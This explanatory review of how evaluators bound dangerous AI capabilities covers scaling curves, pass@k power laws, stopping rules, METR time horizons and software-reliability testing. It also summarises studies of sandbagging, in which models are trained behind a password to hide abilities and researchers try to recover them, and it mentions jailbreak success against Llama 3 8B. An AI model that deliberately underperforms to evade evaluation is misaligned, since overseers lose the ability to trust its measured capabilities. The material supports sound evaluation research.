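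In a second analysis, McFadyen and colleagues did test fresh starts. They compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. HealthBench grades answers on a scale, so for this comparison an answer had to beat the median score to count as a success. With ten short runs, the success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.78 on HealthBench, which had the flattest curve of all the benchmarks, and from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam. Ten attempts also give an unreliable grader more chances to pass a bad answer, but the team checked and found that this didn't explain the gains.

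Splitting the budget does not always help. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, because each short run had too few tokens to make progress. An evaluator trying to find a model's maximum capability has to try both. Counting the best of ten runs also assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded. This may be hard with medical advice, but an attacker will usually know whether they have broken into a network.

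A curve can also go flat because of the tasks in the test. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. If a benchmark contained only hour-long and week-long tasks, a model capable of both would solve the hour-long tasks with millions of tokens, make no visible progress for several more doublings of the budget, and start solving the week-long tasks with billions. The plateau would be due to the lack of tasks of intermediate length. An evaluator can therefore use the relationship as a sign that a budget is too small for tasks of a certain length, but not as proof that it is large enough, because individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

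AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. That would improve on a fixed cap, but all of the problems above would affect it too.

### Why an average curve has no visible end

Even without early stops or gaps between tasks, a curve averaged over many tasks may never show a clear point where it stops rising. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen with repeated independent attempts.

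For a single task with success rate p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, as in the zero-success rule. This chance falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 10%, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred, so for a single task like this it is easy to see when more attempts will barely raise the score.

A benchmark contains tasks with many different values of p. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at each value, so that the average share still unsolved after k attempts is

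U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, the model has almost certainly solved every task except those with a very small p. For these, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Now suppose that near zero the density is proportional to a power of p, f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1), for some positive b. Substituting u = kp moves every k outside the integral:

U(k) ≈ C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The remaining integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the share of tasks in that range is also proportional to k^(−b).

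With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts multiply the unsolved share by 10^(−0.3), or about one half. If 40% of tasks are unsolved after 10 attempts, about 20% are unsolved after 100, 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. Each further tenfold increase solves about half of the remaining tasks, although the shrinking gains of 20, 10 and 5 points look like the approach to a ceiling. The plateau measure works fairly well here, because g doesn't fall below 1 until only about 1.3% of tasks are unsolved.

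Published results can look much like this. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, reports results for a model that could retry each of 500 tasks until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The model left 72% of the tasks unsolved after one attempt and 39.5% after ten. A single tenfold increase in attempts isn't enough to establish a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). They found densities of roughly this form in data on language models solving 128 mathematics problems, and in attempts to get several leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke through its safeguards on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of very hard prompts, so its curve ended quickly.

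An evaluator would need to know how the tasks' success rates are distributed near zero to predict how a curve ends, and measurement is weakest there. After a hundred failures, the evaluator can't tell a very hard task from an impossible one. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the curve has a ceiling of 80%, but if the model solves them once in 10,000 attempts, the curve will look the same for a long time before rising towards 100%.

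*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows how extrapolating from few attempts can go wrong. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly, such as 0.6/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A straight line through the first ten attempts, on logarithmic scales, predicts that well under 1% of tasks will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 5%. This mistake overstates ability, which is the safer direction for a developer worried about a capability threshold. According to Kazdan and colleagues, however, the forecasting method that Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed tends to give success probabilities that are too low, which would understate ability.

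Their own method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task, and allocates more attempts to the hardest tasks. In all their comparisons, which treated the results of 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth, its forecasts were at least as good as those of the older methods. But the method assumes that attempts are independent, which excludes agents that learn from their failed attempts. It also assumes that every task has some chance of success, so the forecast score always approaches 100% as attempts increase. The method can therefore forecast the score after 1,000 attempts, but it can't detect whether the score would level off below 100%.

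### The evidence for real plateaus

HealthBench is still the best evidence that some curves level off. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens, more than nine doublings, added 0.3 points. AISI plausibly suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and a model giving medical advice has nothing to run. The result supports a limited conclusion, that a single long run with this scaffold gains almost nothing after 16,000 tokens. It gives little reason to expect hacking scores to level off too, because a model can easily check whether an attack worked.

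Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, argues that plateaus occur more generally. He wrote the analysis as a fellow of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The team has proposed an international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train models. Such a cap would be much less useful if people could make a model trained below it as capable as they liked by letting it generate more text.

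Ruiloba Portilla collected published scores on four benchmarks that test science, mathematics and the reading of long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. For models from every half-year he examined, the averages rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. The number of tokens that gave the best score generally grew over time.

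These curves mostly connect scores from different models, so they are weak evidence about any single model. If the models that write the most are not the best models, the average will flatten at high token counts even if each model would improve with more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla did test gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at different levels of effort, and each model's scores usually rose with effort, but two or three data points per model are too few to reveal a plateau. He acknowledges that the data are limited and that he left out repeated sampling, the method that raised HealthBench from 0.50 to 0.78. His analysis makes it less likely that question-answering scores keep rising indefinitely in a single pass, but it doesn't give an upper bound for a particular model with tools and many attempts.

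### Stopping when successes become expensive

Irregular has proposed a stopping rule based on the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The rule doesn't depend on finding the ceiling. With a very small budget, a model rarely finishes a hard task, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls until most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong, and then it rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult tasks, and AISI recommends looking for it to estimate ability without overspending.

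But the score is still rising where the cost per success is lowest. If it had stopped rising, extra spending would add no successes and the cost per success would be going up. The rule therefore stops before the plateau, and it can stop very early where each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. In the hacking test, a doubling adds seven points, so a 1% increase in the budget adds about 0.1 points. If each attempt uses its whole budget, the cost per success is lowest when a 1% increase in the budget raises the score by 1% of its current value, which happens at a score of about 10%. An evaluator following the rule would stop at 1 million tokens, before the score reached 31%.

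The attempts in *FC-SWE* show the same conflict in real data. The last column below is the number of tokens used per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Attempts allowed | Tokens used per task | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 27.9% | 8.5 million |
| 3 | 5.6 million | 42.9% | 13.0 million |
| 6 | 9.4 million | 53.0% | 17.7 million |
| 11 | 14.5 million | 61.1% | 23.7 million |

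A single attempt uses the fewest tokens per solved task, although ten more attempts more than double the share of tasks solved. The eleventh attempt uses about 157 million tokens for each additional task it solves, so someone who wanted the most solved tasks per token would have stopped long before it.

The rule describes a criminal who can choose among thousands of similar companies. He has no reason to keep attacking a difficult one, so the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what each break-in costs him. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry will keep paying well beyond the budget where cost per success is lowest. Cheaper tokens don't correct the rule. If tokens are the only cost, halving their price halves the cost per success at every token budget, so the lowest point stays at the same number of tokens, while the spy can now afford twice as many.

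Setting the test budget by what such an attacker could spend makes more sense. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hundred of them would cost less than $6,000, which is little for a criminal group and almost nothing for a government.

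## How much of a known hidden ability elicitation recovers

Evaluators use prompts, worked examples and further training to draw out a model's abilities, but an ordinary test can't show how much they have missed. To find out, researchers measure an ability, train the model to hide it, and then check how much of it they can recover.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the known limit, and the score without it is what an evaluator would normally measure. They then tried to close the gap between the two scores without using the password.

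The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On three of the tasks, they imitated a model with 1 billion parameters.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training, worked well when the researchers had correct solutions to train on. For code and mathematics, one solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

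When the training solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often plateaued far below the scores they reached with the password, no matter how many solutions they trained on. An evaluator without the password could easily have mistaken that plateau for the models' full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on training the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

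The researchers used reinforcement learning for cases when an evaluator has no good solutions but can recognise one. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and bug explanation. It recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, which left few correct answers to train on.

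*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes another option, which is to train a model on labels it has generated itself. This worked as well as training on correct labels on three tasks, including checking mathematical solutions, and better than training on human labels on tasks where models are much better than people.

### Repeats and reversals

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activity, failed on both. This summary comes from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, who went on to overturn the result on steering for multiple-choice questions. ("Sandbagged" means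 deliberately held back.)

Le and colleagues set one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model is unlocked, instead of adding to the activity. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, depending on the model. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. However, the method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which in these tests the researchers got by using the password. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge.

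On a harder lock, which also trains the model's internal activity to differ when the password is missing, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap and the new method recovered nothing. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. Measured recovery also depended on the scoring rule. On a released model with this kind of lock, the new method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model preferred, but 35% when they required coherent text.

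AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that prompting was unreliable, while training on a single correct solution recovered all the hidden performance, provided the solution was for the right kind of task. One model hid only its hacking ability, and training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. The testers ran out of time before they could set up training on hacking tasks, so the recovery of hacking ability comes from a later analysis. For each model, they kept the stage of training with the best test score, which probably makes the recovery look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

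Fine-tuning did much worse in Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. On two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning the whole model gave accuracies of 28% and 18%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. This reverses the usual ranking of the two methods, although accuracies can't be compared directly with shares of a gap.

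The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples for fine-tuning in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. With so few examples, luck also matters a good deal. The 28% is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

The ranking of methods also changes from model to model. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to answer exam questions wrongly and then tried to undo this. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score by 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by 36 points and Mistral's by 44. A recovery rate is therefore specific to a combination of method, model, type of task and amount of effort.

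### What a score of 36% suggests

A reliable recovery rate would serve as a modulus of convergence, turning a measured score into an upper bound. Suppose a method recovers 90% of the hidden ability in password tests, and a new model scores 36% on the hacking tasks after the same method is applied. The obvious calculation, 36% / 0.9, puts the true ability at 40%.

That treats the rate as a share of the whole ability, but the rates that Le and colleagues measured are shares of a gap. Let b be the score before elicitation, m the score afterwards and S the limit. The recovery rate r is

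r = (m − b) / (S − b)

and solving for the limit gives

S = b + (m − b) / r

If the new model scored 9% before elicitation, the estimate is 9 + 27/0.9 = 39%. The 40% estimate assumes it started from zero. Here, the recovery rate affects the estimate much more than the starting score does.

| Recovery rate | Implied limit |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 66% | 50% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 19% | none below 100% |

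Because the threshold is 50%, the developer only needs to be confident that the method recovered at least 66% of the gap. Fine-tuning was well above that on all eleven models with an ordinary lock and far below it on the harder lock. Whether 36% is reassuring depends mostly on whether the model's own gap is more like an ordinary lock or the harder one.

Even for ordinary locks, an average of 90% doesn't guarantee 90% for the next model. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% on average in each of the eleven models that Le and colleagues tested. If those models were a random sample of a larger group, the zero-success rule, applied to models instead of trials, would give 95% confidence that the same holds for at least 76% of the group, so nearly a quarter could still fall short. But the eleven were not a random sample, since they came from three families of open models.

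The evaluator also has to match the effort used to measure the rate. A rate measured with several hundred correct solutions is a poor guide to how much ability an evaluator will recover with four, or with several hundred mediocre ones. For a dangerous ability, good solutions may be hard to obtain, especially if the model is better at the task than its testers.

### Locks and natural gaps

A trained-in lock may be easier to undo than a natural gap. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, the lock behaved like a switch. Accuracy stayed low until one internal value passed a threshold, then jumped. In two models, two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the switch. An ability that a model rarely shows for other reasons may have no such switch. Taylor and colleagues warn that, for this sort of reason, their own good results may not generalize.

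Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that locks are easy to remove because researchers add them late. They trained models with only 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as for models that got it afterwards. This is mildly encouraging, though the task is much simpler than hacking a network.

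Natural gaps can also be easier to close. A model that fails because it misread the answer format may need only a clearer instruction, which nobody has trained it to resist. So evaluators need not always assume a result as low as the 19% on the harder lock.

A more basic difficulty is that password tests measure ability that the right prompt would reveal, and many natural gaps are of another kind. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the tests don't measure what a model gains from tools, scaffolds or very large training runs. A 90% recovery rate from password tests therefore has no bearing on the 14 points that a better scaffold would have added in the hacking test. In a closer test, evaluators would keep a good scaffold secret and measure how much of its advantage a second team could reproduce with the bare model and a fixed number of working hours.

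Recovery rates don't cover abilities that nobody knows how to elicit. To plant an ability and measure it, researchers must first get the model to show it, so every rate comes from abilities that someone had already elicited. If those are easier to elicit than the rest, the rates are too high for the rest, and experiments of this kind can't show by how much.

Even the "known" limit can be too low. In the model with only its hacking ability locked, the password raised the score on hacking tasks by 13 points, but training on one solved task raised it by about 35, a recovery rate of roughly 270% by the formula above. A model with no lock gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions from the same training.

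The extra 22 points on the hacking tasks might reflect ability that the password had failed to unlock, or ability that the training added. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making a model more reliable at things it could already do from making it able to do new things. The distinction matters to a developer who lets customers send prompts but not train the model, but it matters much less if attackers can do the training themselves.

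Researchers can also estimate limits without planting anything. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores from thousands of open models that developers had trained further in many ways. For each amount of computing power used in the original training, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. This boundary stayed nearly the same from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics. The performance gaps in this data are natural, which is an advantage over locks. But the boundary is only the best that developers had achieved by a given date, so an evaluator who treated the early mathematics boundary as a ceiling would have been wrong.

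### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

A recovery rate is usable only if evaluators record their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. In July 2025 AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist meant to make such work reproducible and comparable across its teams. Researchers using it must establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test data out of the material they use for tuning, and account for differences between the two.

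Researchers then report their results in a common format, including the methods that didn't help. AISI says this is to avoid duplicated effort, but reporting unsuccessful methods also helps calibration, because averaging only the successful attempts would overstate the recovery rate. The checklist also covers fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that could improve performance. The last item is the hardest to complete because nobody can tell when they have tried every technique.

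In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the UK, the United States and the European Union. It recommends splitting the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning, and they should record every setting they tried and discarded. The network also considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation, which means writing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before starting work on the model.

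The split prevents evaluators from tuning a prompt to the quirks of particular tasks and mistaking the result for ability, but it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. If the developer with 100 hacking tasks kept 25 for the final score and the model solved 8 of them, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be from about 15% to 54%, with 95% confidence. That range includes the 50% threshold even before allowing for any ability the elicitation missed. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a developer this close to a threshold would need several times as many tasks.

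## METR's time horizon when the tests run out

More effort can raise a score only while the test still contains tasks that the model fails. Once a model solves nearly all of them, evaluators lose their upper bound on its ability for a different reason: the test has too few tasks hard enough to show the model's limit. The best-known example is the *time horizon*, a measure that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes for leading models.

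A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate p at each task length t:

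p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

### A curve with no failures at the long end

If β is 1, a model with a horizon of h hours has odds of h/t of solving a t-hour task. A model with a horizon of 16 hours solves 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks. Suppose a test has ten 16-hour tasks and none longer, and a model solves s of them. Its observed odds of success on those tasks are s/(10 − s), and setting these equal to h/16 gives h = 16s/(10 − s).

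| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 4 to 70 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours | 13 to 620 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours | 20 to 6,300 hours |
| 10 of 10 | none | 36 hours or more |

When a model solves nine of the ten tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a single failure. Once it solves all ten, a longer horizon always fits better than a shorter one, so there is no best estimate and no upper bound. The lower bound of 36 hours also depends on the assumed slope. If the success rate drops steeply beyond the horizon (β = 20), a model with a 20-hour horizon would solve all ten tasks 89% of the time.

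Running the same tasks again doesn't improve the estimate. If the model attempted each task 100 times and always succeeded, the formula would raise the lower bound from 36 hours to about 4,300, but only because it treats repeated attempts as new evidence. There would still be no upper bound. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

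In the hacking test, more effort could still have raised the score, because the model had failed 69 tasks. Once a model has solved every task, measuring any further ability requires longer or harder tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the longest tasks

Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its upper bound was more than five times the estimate.

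Two estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizon are in circulation. METR's first, from 20 February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with an upper bound of 98 hours. On 3 March METR lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep slopes and so lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

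Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The test had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so much of the evidence for an upper bound comes from the other five. METR calculates its intervals by drawing random sets of tasks from its collection, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each set. If it drew only from these 19 tasks, about 2% of the sets would contain at most one of the five unsolved tasks. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of the fits exceed, so it would depend on sets with almost no unsolved tasks.

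Because there is so little evidence from long tasks, results on other tasks can change the estimate in unexpected ways. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

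AISI had the same problem with its cyber horizons. Only six of its short hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The upper bounds on both models' horizons were therefore very large. AISI found that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate horizons at all. The cap produces enough failures to fit a curve, but the resulting estimate gives no upper bound on what the models could do for an attacker with a larger budget.

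### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR responded by building longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour figure is probably not comparable with the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6. An increase from 12 to 27 hours between February and November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice as long as the one METR reports. The most likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for their length.

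The update's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them, so human performance is no longer a higher standard to measure them against. Models still fall short on tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these still leave room to measure improvement, but a program can't score them, and models are getting better at them too.

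Longer tasks also take more skilled work to calibrate. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and some attempts would fail. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its earlier collection.

Cotra doubts that the measure will still make sense for tasks that take weeks. People can split a month-long software project into parts, so a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to manage copies of itself through a project of any size. Such a model would have no finite time horizon. Cotra thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

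### What two reanalyses found

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models from before the November update. They estimated the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability together using item-response theory, a set of techniques from exam scoring. They related difficulty to the time humans take using a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

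The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 measures the researchers used, mostly because it gave better estimates for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The researchers do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the data, so going from 30 hours to 60 could be a small step or a very large one.

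The second check concerns the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had completed, and tasks with estimated times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR's own rough correction for random errors in task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

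Doubling times are stable because a shared error cancels out. If every task length is overestimated by a factor c, so is every horizon. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line up by log c without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out.

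### Triggers based on a level or a trend

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model's horizon exceeds 40 hours. If the measured horizon is 27 hours but could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so the measurement can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A policy could instead require the safeguards on the date the trend is due to reach 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about two months after a measurement of 27 hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, so the true crossing could fall anywhere from two months before the measurement to more than six months after it. This range is still wide, but a developer can plan for it by starting work on the safeguards early.

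The trend has its own problems, including its sensitivity to the choice of tasks. METR's previous change of tasks, which also changed which models it included, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. A release decision concerns a single model, which may not follow the trend.

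Extrapolating the trend also requires assuming the shape of its curve, and Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data don't establish which shape is right. Moss also thinks METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas most of METR's own alternative fits make them even longer. Moss calculates that the tenfold error would change forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it would affect the level of the trend but not its growth rate.

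In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) also disputes the growth rate. He estimates that 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own research work. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. The METR-based figures are converted from another index of AI ability, so the factor of 33 is shaky. The comparison is still a good reason not to apply a trend from tidy, checkable tasks to all work. It matters less for hacking, where success is easy to check.

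The appropriate success rate also depends on the use. An attacker can fail many times and still succeed, so a security policy might reasonably use the 10% horizon. On the example curve, this is nine times the 50% horizon and even further beyond the longest tasks. Someone relying on a model to work unsupervised would want the 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 trials of the zero-success rule.

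A level can still trigger safeguards if the policy compares it with the upper end of the interval. Opus 4.6 would have needed the stronger safeguards in March, because its upper bound of 66 hours is above the 40-hour level, and a model that solved every task would need them automatically. The rule would also apply to some harmless models, since the model that solved only five of the ten 16-hour tasks has an upper bound of 70 hours. A developer who objected would have to pay for longer tasks. Developers can use the trend to help decide when to commission them. If the longest tasks are four times the current horizon, models will reach that length in two doublings, or about seven months, and the upper bound will become unreliable well before then.

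## Estimating undiscovered flaws in software and in AI safeguards

Software engineers had to decide when to stop looking for flaws long before anyone red-teamed a language model. In August 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. In formal learning theory, the claim that a program has no bugs is called refutable but not verifiable.

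Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) uses the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that checked ten billion multiplications a second would now finish in three weeks, but it would need about 10^21 years to check the 64-bit multiplication that modern processors perform. Dijkstra concluded that engineers should stop treating programs as black boxes and instead prove them correct from their text. Most engineers kept testing, and some of them worked out how much confidence a test that finds no errors can justify.

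### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

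By the zero-success rule, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure to support this claim. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the software, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. In 1993, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. If software only just met that requirement, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000.

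Running tests faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take only 16 months. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much.

Butler and Finelli also considered *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to a program's failure rate as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate the curve. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six programs down to the required rate. Even if the trend held, finding the last bug engineers had to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

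Further gains in reliability take more and more testing because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

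Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for software that has run for t hours without failing. If an engineer has no other information about the failure rate, the probability that the software runs for a further x hours without failing is

t / (t + x)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An engineer can give even odds of a billion failure-free hours only after already seeing a billion, or with other strong reasons to expect them.

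### When the test has already found a failure

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) asked what a regulator should require after a test has failed. They considered software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors show danger. Testing had to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail at most once per 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand and the engineers fix the fault. The regulator could ignore the 999 successes and make the repaired version pass the same test from the beginning.

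That can be too lenient, because software that fails once in 1,000 demands passes a test of this length about 1% of the time. An owner who keeps resubmitting it will eventually get a pass without fixing anything.

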